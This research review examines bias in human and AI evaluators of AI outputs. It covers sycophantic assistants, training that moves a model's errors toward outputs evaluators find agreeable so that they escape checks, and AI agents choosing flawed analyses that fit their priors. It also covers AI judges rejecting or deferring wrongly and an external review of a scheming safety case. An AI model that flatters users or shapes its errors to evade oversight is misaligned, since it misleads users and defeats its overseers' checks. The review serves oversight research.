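### Whether raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what its user or evaluator already believes or wants to hear. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five of the assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

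To see whether evaluators had encouraged models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and calculated how well each feature predicted the evaluator's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and evaluators also favoured truthful responses.

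In another experiment, crowd-workers chose between a response that corrected a misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were not the people who held the misconception, and they could not look anything up, so their mistakes suggest that they sometimes could not tell which response was true, rather than that they disliked the truth.

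Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers instead sampled many responses and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, some kinds of sycophancy decreased.

An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so a preference for agreement can be a preference for good answers. To separate this from agreement with users who are wrong, a later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of test items.

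The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often evaluators preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. In every dataset, the most common result was that the two responses were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
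| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, evaluators preferred agreement much more strongly for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. This weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. Chatbot Arena fits that explanation better, because its evaluators strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. They are members of the public who vote on answers to their own messages, so the view in the message is usually the evaluator's own. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, crowd-workers chose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

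None of these datasets includes what evaluators believed before they read the responses, so the evidence that evaluators approve errors they find pleasing is indirect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found causes of sycophancy that do not depend on human judgments. Putting a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Developers' instructions to AI judges can also raise inappropriate agreement.

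### What agreeable answers do to beliefs

Sycophancy can mislead even an unbiased evaluator. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a perfect Bayesian who tells a chatbot about a hypothesis and asks for more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the hypothesis, but the person treats them as a fair sample.

Suppose someone is trying to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, using even numbers up to 20. They think the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or "any three even numbers", and the second is correct. They mention the first rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. Only eight sequences fit the first rule, while 1,000 fit the second. If the person assumes the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the first rule, so they become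 99% sure of the wrong answer. A random sequence of even numbers would almost certainly have ruled out the first rule.

Batista and Griffiths show that such conversations do not bring people closer to the truth on average. If people propose each hypothesis *h* as often as their first evidence *d₀* justifies, and the chatbot then supplies an example *d₁* to match, their average belief stays the same:

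$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=P(h\mid d_0)$$

People become surer of the rule they proposed, whether it is right or wrong, and they all feel that they have learned something.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover the rule "all three numbers must be even" while talking to GPT-5.1. When the chatbot showed random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. When the chatbot behaved as it normally would, only 5.9% did, about as few as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses (8.4%). Its normal behaviour also made people more confident. The group that saw random sequences had more dropouts than the others, which may have affected the comparison, but the gap is large.

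Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less cause for worry. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, and others decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

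Although the chatbot was sycophantic, it moved people away from their first leanings. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and decisions with a correct answer became slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. Instructing the chatbot to be even more sycophantic removed most of the benefit, but people who used it still did not become significantly more polarised than those who had no chatbot.

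In the number-game experiment, each example either fitted a person's guess or did not, so a chatbot that offered only fitting examples gave no sign when the guess was wrong. In the decision experiment, even a flattering chatbot mentioned some points that people had missed. A sycophantic model probably does the most harm when an evaluator relies on it to choose the evidence and has no other way to learn what it left out.

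Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants rated the more sycophantic version of the chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that evaluators do not reward unlimited flattery. However, Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality.

### Prior knowledge as a defence

An evaluator with no prior opinion has little protection against a persuasive model. Suppose a model can argue just as convincingly for false claims as for true ones. A convincing argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the claim is true. An evaluator who starts at 50% and mistakenly assigns the argument a ratio of 9 will move to 90% and accept a false claim. One who has good grounds for starting at 5% and makes the same mistake will reach only 32% and still reject the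 claim.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, tested evaluators who had little relevant knowledge. (Scalable oversight is research on how people can check AI systems that know more than they do.) In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered 75% of the questions correctly, but they knew only that it was right most of the time.

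Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. On average, after questioning the model, they multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. This shows some discernment, but they still became more confident in the model's mistakes.

Time and internet access did not solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They were about 74% accurate, while the answers themselves were 75% accurate. Their research made them more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. People who search for support for an answer they have just read may find some, as with the chatbot that supplied matching examples.

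In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with an AI assistant did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed it and found that, on general knowledge questions, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. The successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and copied the AI's when they didn't. If so, their success came mostly from what they already knew, much as experience helped some radiologists resist wrong suggestions from an AI.

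The case for rejecting answers that contradict an evaluator's expectations becomes weaker as models improve. Suppose an evaluator is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and that the evaluator and the model make unrelated mistakes. If the model is right 60% of the time, it will be right in only 27% of their disagreements, so the evaluator should usually reject an answer they disagree with. If the model is also right 80% of the time, each will be right in half of the disagreements. If the model is right 95% of the time, it will be right in 83% of them, and most of the answers rejected by an evaluator who always trusts their own view will be correct.

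### An example with 1,000 outputs

Uneven checking can be a sensible use of time. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 outputs. They agree with the conclusions of 700, of which 70 are wrong, and disagree with 300, of which 120 are wrong. They lightly check the outputs they agree with and catch 40% of the errors, missing 42. They closely check the outputs they disagree with and catch 90% of the errors, missing 12, for a total of 54 missed errors.

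If the evaluator instead checked both groups equally well and caught 70% of the errors in each, 57 errors would get through. Uneven checking misses slightly fewer because the outputs the evaluator disagrees with are four times as likely to be wrong (40% against 10%), so an evaluator with good priors is right to check those more closely.

The result depends on where the errors are. If *a* of the 190 errors are in agreeable outputs, the number that uneven checks pass is:

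$$0.6a+0.1(190-a)=19+0.5a$$

Checking all outputs equally strictly lets 57 errors through, regardless of which outputs contain them. Uneven checking therefore lets more errors through than equal checking once more than 76 errors are in outputs that evaluators find agreeable. The example starts with 70 errors in those outputs, which is already close to that point.

Training can shift a model's errors toward outputs the evaluator finds agreeable. Under uneven checks, an agreeable error has a 60% chance of passing and a disagreeable one has a 10% chance. If the developer rewards the model for outputs that pass, an agreeable error is six times as likely to earn a reward as a disagreeable one. In the extreme case, training moves all 190 errors into agreeable outputs without reducing their number.

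| | Errors that uneven checks catch | Errors that uneven checks pass | Errors that even checks pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 136 | 54 | 57 |
| After training moves every error | 76 | 114 | 57 |

The model makes as many errors as before, but the evaluator now finds 76 of them instead of 136 and misses twice as many. The developer could easily mistake the drop in errors found for an improvement in the model.

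These figures leave out the correct outputs that evaluators reject. If close checks also rejected 10% of correct outputs, the evaluator would reject 18 of the 180 correct outputs that they disagreed with. Training would then discourage the model from giving such answers, so the evaluator would have fewer chances to discover that their view was wrong.

No study has shown that training moves errors on this scale. The preferences Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured are mostly weak, and evaluators also reward truthfulness. But uneven checking that works well on one version of a model may not work on the next, so developers cannot assume it is safe just because it once saved time.

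### When the answer key shares the AI's mistakes

To count an evaluator's errors, researchers need a reference standard, a set of answers they treat as correct. If an AI learned from the same answers, researchers may mark an evaluator correct for copying the AI's mistakes.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of reference labels can matter. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI had been trained on labels from the same public collection as the test images. Measured against that collection's labels, the students' accuracy was 60.4% alone and 65.3% with the AI, a significant gain.

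The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images without seeing the original labels. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, the AI's help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the indeterminate images, where the AI had steered students towards the collection's labels.

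Errors in an answer key can hide misplaced trust in an AI, as two of the images show. Both the collection's labels and the AI classed them as healthy, but the panel found osteoarthritis. Students agreed with the AI on these images 51 times. These answers were all correct according to the collection's labels but wrong according to the panel's grades. On three other images, the AI found disease that the original labels missed, so agreeing with it was wrong according to those labels but correct according to the panel's grades.

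The panel may also be wrong, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the apparent benefit of AI depends on which experts supply the answers. The risk would be greater if a developer used AI-assisted labels like the students' as the reference for a later model, because an evaluator who caught one of the first AI's mistakes would then be marked wrong.

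### Developers who judge their own models

Developers also have to weigh evidence that a model they built is unsafe. They may have good reason to expect it to be safe, and they stand to lose money and time if it is not. Because their expectations match their wishes, motivated skepticism is as hard to identify here as it was in the death-penalty experiment.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous. A test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, the probability rises to 14%, so the alarm is probably false and the developer has good reason to run another test. If an independent second test raises no alarm, the probability falls to 3.5%, still above the original 2%.

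A team that believes only the second result ignores the alarm. As with the repeated medical tests, retesting only after alarms also misses more dangerous models (36% instead of 20%). If releasing a dangerous model is 30 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should release a model only when the probability that it is dangerous is below about 3.2%. For this model, the probability was below that threshold before any testing but is above it after one alarm and one clean result, so the developer should now hold it back.

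Some developers now present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and industries such as carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineering mailing list, she claims that most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect, and that reviewers have the same bias as the writers. She prefers rules, based on past experience, that tell companies which safety tasks to carry out.

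Critics of safety cases often cite the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's accident report, which calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* quotes the report's description of the wider problem as a "culture of paper safety".

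Peter Wilkinson, a former regulator of offshore oil and gas, accepts much of Leveson's point about bias. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014), he replies that Britain and Australia require a regulator to challenge each safety case rigorously for this reason. He also argues that fixed rules have the same weakness, because they assume that anyone who follows them will be safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reject some of the criticisms but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

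Wilkinson's answer requires regulators with enough time and knowledge to mount a challenge. Leveson doubted the United States could provide such regulators for offshore oil, where about 60 inspectors covered 3,500 installations. Her preferred rules are also harder to write for advanced AI, which has a short history and no established engineering standard for how much testing is enough.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, think AI developers inevitably have blind spots when they assess their own systems. They recommend that challengers inside and outside the company review each safety case with the explicit goal of finding flaws. Their calculations also show how a little leniency can add up. They examined a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks, in which every part had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment,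 a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each part. If the evidence justified only 95% confidence in each part, and the parts were independent, confidence in the whole should be about 70%, but a developer who was slightly too generous about each part could report 95%.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside challenge to Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer does not want. DeepMind argued that a model would need to understand its own situation and to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

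Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They found that it did not define "severe harm" and that it offered little more than an analogy to support an important assumption, that ordinary oversight stops people from causing such harm. They also found counterexamples that did not require anyone to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of mistaken orders and losses of more than $460 million.

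These examples show that DeepMind's argument relied on a premise that outsiders could quickly call into question, but not that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, but could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to release the model. They mention one similar effort, in which the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models.

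Researchers still have little direct evidence of how much expectations bias the people who review safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another contributor to the mailing list reports seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, said he and Leveson have a scientific disagreement about whether an explicit argument for safety makes reviewers more biased. He suggested an experiment that would lead some reviewers to believe a system was probably safe and then measure how many of its faults they missed.

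## Whether AI evaluators show the same selective disbelief

An AI evaluator might doubt surprising evidence too much, even though it has no political party to defend and no bonus that depends on a model's release. Prior beliefs explain much of the selective disbelief seen in people, and language models also treat some claims as more likely than others. Developers therefore might not avoid the problem by having AI systems check outputs instead of people.

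### The same data under three descriptions

Yang (*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, 2026) tested four agents: GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented patient records and had to decide whether an exposure causes pharyngeal (throat) cancer. Yang labeled the exposure COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol use or "Exposure X", but kept the numbers the same.

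Yang had already measured what the agents expected by having each one compare the three claims two at a time and choose the more likely one. Yang varied the order and wording, and combined 162 choices into a score for each claim. All four agents rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely. The scores measure only how strongly an agent favours one claim over another, not the probability it assigns to either.

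Two other tasks used the same method. In one, agents looked for fraud in election results that supposedly came from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. In the other, they forecast whether an attack would succeed, with the attacker and defender described as China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or two unnamed states. The correct answer was always yes, but reasonable-looking analyses could also lead to no. Each dataset had ten versions, and each agent ran five times per version and description, for a total of 1,800 runs.

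In all three tasks, agents answered yes most often when the description fitted their priors and least often when it contradicted them. The gap was largest in the medical task, where agents answered yes more often for alcohol than for vaccination, by 84 percentage points for Claude, 70 for Gemini and 88 for GLM.

Some of this gap is defensible, because alcohol causes throat cancer and there is no good reason to think vaccination does. Suppose an agent gives the alcohol claim a 95% probability and the vaccine claim 1%, and the data have a likelihood ratio of 10 in both cases. The agent should then give the alcohol claim 99.5% and the vaccine claim 9%, so it should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

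That answer can still mislead a user who wants to know what the data show. If the user, like the agent, already doubts that vaccines cause cancer and treats the agent's "no" as new evidence, the user counts the same prior twice.

### Choosing an analysis by its result

Prior beliefs can justify a different conclusion, but not choosing a worse analysis because the agent prefers its result. Yang built the medical data to detect whether agents did this. An agent could correctly adjust for differences between patients that existed before the exposure, such as age and earlier illnesses. It could also adjust for doctor visits and medication after the exposure, which is a mistake here because the exposure may have affected them. The correct adjustment showed that the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer, while the flawed one made the harm look smaller or even disappear.

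Yang then ran 600 more analyses on data in which the exposure was harmless. The correct adjustment showed no effect, and the flawed one made the exposure look harmful. An agent biased toward finding vaccines safe and alcohol harmful would now have to use the flawed adjustment for alcohol rather than for vaccines. The table shows how often each agent chose the flawed adjustment for its final answer.

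| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude and GLM usually chose the flawed adjustment for later doctor visits when it made vaccination look safer, but never in the second set of data, where it made vaccination look dangerous. If they had simply believed that vaccine studies should adjust for later visits, they would have done so in both sets. In the second set, Gemini and GLM chose the flawed adjustment more often for alcohol than for vaccination, reversing their earlier pattern. Claude's preference disappeared but did not reverse.

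The agents also searched longer after an unexpected result. On the harmful data, after first fitting the correct adjustment, Claude ran an average of 4.5 further commands when the exposure was a vaccine and 1.1 when it was alcohol. GLM ran 4.2 and 1.9. On the harmless data, three of the four agents searched longer when the exposure was alcohol, though Claude's averages were close (1.65 commands against 1.52). Longer searching is weak evidence of bias, since a surprising result deserves more checking.

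The flawed adjustment explains only part of the gap in conclusions. Gemini's 70-point gap means that it concluded that the vaccine was harmless in at least 70% of its vaccine runs on the harmful data, yet it relied on the flawed adjustment in only 8%. In most of its vaccine runs, then, Gemini reached that conclusion without the flawed adjustment, which looks more like a strong prior than a search for a convenient method.

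GPT-5.6 Sol had similar priors about vaccines and alcohol, but the description hardly changed its yes-or-no answers in the medical and military tasks and changed them only somewhat in the election task. Yang found that it often applied a fixed analytical rule regardless of the intermediate results. It was still often inaccurate. On the harmless data, it wrongly reported an effect in 26% of vaccine runs, 32% of alcohol runs and 40% of runs with the unnamed exposure.

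Clearer instructions also reduced the bias. GLM originally found harm in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccine runs, a gap of 88 percentage points. When Yang told the agent to estimate the exposure's total causal effect, the gap fell to 72 points. When Yang also made clear that the visits and medication came after the exposure, it fell to 54. GLM still found harm in every alcohol run but in only 46% of vaccine runs, so misunderstanding the task explains only some of its behaviour.

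### Whether a model can be motivated

Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. A Bayesian and a motivated reasoner can reach the same conclusion, so the case for motivated reasoning depends on how the agents worked. The clearest evidence comes from one task, and the reversal was incomplete. The data were also artificial, and no user could question an agent's choices.

Yang uses "motivated" to describe searching for, using or judging evidence selectively, in ways that favour a conclusion the prior supports. By that definition, the readers in Edwards and Smith's memory-search model could be motivated even though they have no wish to disbelieve. Kunda's definition of motivated reasoning, however, requires wanting a conclusion, and Yang's experiments do not show that the agents wanted anything. "Belief" is also a loose term here. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues,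 2025) uses it only for the confidence that a model's output expresses.

A model could have something that works like a wish to reach a particular conclusion. If training rewarded a model for never endorsing a vaccine scare, the model might avoid saying that a vaccine was harmful even when it assigned that conclusion a high probability. To test this, researchers would have to change the reward for an answer without changing the probability the model assigns to it.

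Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, came closest to testing whether AI evaluators show the same selective disbelief. They repeated four political experiments with ten models. Some of the original instructions encouraged accuracy, while others encouraged loyalty, for example by telling people they would have to justify their party affiliation. The models' average answers did not closely follow the human pattern in any of the four studies.

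This does not show that the models judged evenly. A model with no party has no partisan loyalty to bias its judgment, and the task did not let it choose an analysis. Many models also declined to answer, and only three gave enough answers in all four studies. The models that rated arguments were less consistent than people, since their opinions on a policy matched their ratings of the arguments for and against it less closely.

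Dash and colleagues (2026) report that models given personas show human-like motivated reasoning. But when Pate and colleagues gave models demographic personas in one of their four experiments, the models still did not reproduce the human results.

Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs about immigration and observed how those beliefs affected their analyses. In the first of ten rounds, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next and again when they chose which result to report, reaching 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

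The results depended heavily on how the agents measured immigration. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to show that immigration reduced support for welfare, while those that used new arrivals tended to show the opposite. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using new arrivals. One anti-immigration agent and one pro-immigration agent found nearly the same negative effect. The first treated it as a finding, while the second suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and planned further controls.

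This resembles what Yang found, but a persona is partly an instruction, so the agents may just have been following it. Yang's agents had no persona, so Yang's results are better evidence about an evaluator that a developer uses without customizing it. The choice of model also matters, since in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), different models with the same persona sometimes reached quite different conclusions from the same data.

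### AI judges that disagree with the answer key

The agents in these studies produced evidence, but an evaluator has to judge it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges on marking answers against a key. The researchers replaced correct entries in the key with false ones that contradicted the judges' prior knowledge. A judge that followed instructions should have accepted answers that matched the false entries.

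Many AI evaluators did not reliably follow an answer key that contained false entries. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at applying the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when correct entries were replaced with randomly chosen false ones, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the key. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made the drop larger for random false entries but smaller for plausible ones.

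These judges were right about the facts, so their failure to follow the answer key is harmful only if the key should take priority. The key should take priority when a fact has changed since the judge was trained, or when the judge is wrong. The judges followed false keys better on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge was probably weaker.

Lee and colleagues also looked at questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original key. The judge marked answers about as accurately with that key as with one changed to match its own answer. Disagreeing with the key was not enough to make a judge ignore it, perhaps because judges are less sure of the answers they get wrong.

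AI judges can also defer too much. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a false note in the instructions, attributed to an expert, led AI judges to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten right without it. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then gave the agent a failing grade because the note said the work was incomplete. In about 70% of such reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. On four of the five datasets, false notes criticizing good work misled judges more often than false notes praising bad work.

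That expectation came from outside the judge, so the result is not selective disbelief based on the judge's own prior beliefs. A model that follows an answer key faithfully might also be more likely to follow a false note, but neither study tested the same model on both tasks.

He and colleagues tested whether models move towards their own starting beliefs as they reason, including when they predicted whether a conference would accept a research paper. A Bayesian's starting belief should not predict which way the belief will move. He and colleagues estimate:

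$$\text{change in belief}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{starting belief}$$

If claims that start at 80% end at 84% on average, and claims that start at 20% end at 16%, then *β₁* is about 0.13. It should be zero for a Bayesian. Positive values were common across models and subjects. A model that started out too cautious would also have a positive value, but models with higher values tended to make worse forecasts, which suggests they were becoming overconfident.

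AI judges also resemble people in how they come to accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges that accepted wrong answers usually checked too little, while judges that rejected correct ones built a faulty argument against them. The study does not show that the rejected answers contradicted the judges' beliefs, but a judge that argues hardest against answers it doubts would be especially likely to reject correct answers in this way.

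### Evaluators that share a model's beliefs

A biased evaluator does less damage if its biases differ from those of the model it checks. Suppose, as in the earlier example, an evaluator catches 40% of errors in outputs that agree with its beliefs and 90% in outputs that do not. If the model makes 100 errors, half of them in outputs that agree with the evaluator's beliefs, the evaluator catches 65. If the two share beliefs and 80 of the errors are in such outputs, it catches only 50. With shared beliefs, the model would also doubt a true but surprising result it had produced, and so would the evaluator.

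Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

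Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger ones, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A developer who uses an older model to check a newer one could therefore reject some of the answers that make the newer model better.

The problem is worse when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

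Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth when the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Their errors had much less in common with those of smaller open-weight models.

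Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Even this may be more overlap than chance would produce. If two judges each make random errors on 10% of items, both will be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either gets wrong. The overlap probably depends on the task, since judges can make different mistakes when checking a detailed list of requirements than when choosing the better of two answers.

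These studies measure shared errors, which can come from similar training or reasoning as well as from shared beliefs. Yang measured shared beliefs more directly. All four agents, each from a different developer, ranked the vaccine and alcohol claims in the same order and rated fraud as more likely in Venezuela than in the United States. AI agents may also share habits of method. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), human researchers made 32 analytical choices that neither of two AI agents ever made. An AI reviewer with the same habits might not notice that those choices were missing.

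None of these experiments had one of Yang's agents review another's analysis. The nearest evidence comes from Miao and colleagues' study, in which an AI reviewer passed reports from opposing personas at similar rates. The reviewer worked from summaries of each report's methods, such as the sample and control variables, so it may have had little chance to react to the conclusions. If Claude used the flawed adjustment and reported that a vaccine was harmless, a reviewer with the same prior would have less reason to question the method than if Claude had reported harm.

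## Procedures meant to make evaluators judge evidence evenly

People and AI systems can both judge evidence unevenly, so replacing one with the other does not solve the problem. Researchers have also tried changing what evaluators are asked, what they see and when they see it. Most of these procedures come from psychology, journals or forensic laboratories, and only a few have been tried on people checking an AI.

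### Asking evaluators to imagine the opposite result

The easiest procedure is to tell evaluators to be fair. Taber and Lodge gave this instruction to everyone in their experiments, and the bias remained. Because everyone received it, the experiments cannot show whether it reduced the bias.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) told some people to be fair and unbiased, and told others to keep asking themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite. In two experiments with 150 participants, they found that the second instruction reduced bias more than the first.

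To counter disconfirmation bias, evaluators can be asked whether they would judge the same evidence the same way if it had supported the opposite conclusion. A reader who objects that an unwelcome survey left out several countries then has to consider whether the omission would have mattered in a welcome one. A reader who welcomes a survey's findings is prompted to look for faults they would otherwise miss.

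This procedure takes little time, but it depends on evaluators answering honestly. It works better for judging particular faults, such as a small sample, than for judging how far to trust the evidence overall, because a surprising result can reasonably lower that trust.

A related exercise can reduce deference. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a suggested number pulls people's estimates towards it, and found that experts who listed reasons the number was wrong were less affected. An evaluator could do the same with an AI's estimate, but someone who already gives the AI too little weight might then give it even less.

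### Rewarding accuracy

Some apparent bias may come from people giving the answer they want to be true when they know, or could work out, a better one. Markus Prior and colleagues tested this in two nationally representative surveys by asking partisans factual questions about the economy. Paying for correct answers, or stressing accuracy, reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about half.

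This supports the political scientist James Druckman's argument that laboratory studies overstate the bias, since participants often have little reason to be accurate. But incentives do not remove the bias entirely. In Thaler's experiment, people put more trust in messages that favoured their party, even though they could earn more by being accurate.

Druckman and McGrath (2019) also argue, in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning could come from people who want to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. Paying evaluators to be accurate would do little to resolve that disagreement. Evaluators might do better to agree on what counts as a serious fault before they see any results.

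Rewarding evaluators for accuracy also requires some outputs whose correct answers are known. If the answer key contains an AI's mistakes, as in the study of knee X-rays, evaluators who copy those mistakes will earn the bonus.

### Hiding the result or the source

Mahoney's reviewers rated the same methods differently depending on the results they saw. To prevent this, some journals now offer registered reports. They review a study's question and methods, and agree to publish the study whatever the results, before the researchers collect the data.

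A developer could have a colleague or a program remove the conclusion from an AI agent's analysis before an evaluator reads it. The evaluator would grade the methods and list any faults before seeing the result, so they could not check unwelcome results more harshly than welcome ones.

Hiding the result also prevents evaluators from using it to spot errors. An estimate that immigration triples support for welfare should make a reader suspect a coding error, even if the methods look sound. Evaluators therefore need to see the result eventually, but they can record their view of the methods first.

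Miao and colleagues did not tell their trained readers whether a person or an AI had done the work. Hiding this prevents evaluators from using AI origin as an excuse to dismiss evidence, and from trusting an AI too readily. There is little sign that labels cause selective dismissal, so the benefit may be small. But a reader who does not know about the agent may not ask how many analyses it ran before choosing one. Evaluators could be told that number without learning who or what ran the analyses.

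### Controlling the order of information

Forensic laboratories have a more general version of this procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the notes afterwards but must record each change.

The case of Brandon Mayfield shows why the order in which examiners look at prints matters. The FBI wrongly linked Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had begun to see features in the Madrid print that were not there, because they had seen them in Mayfield's prints.

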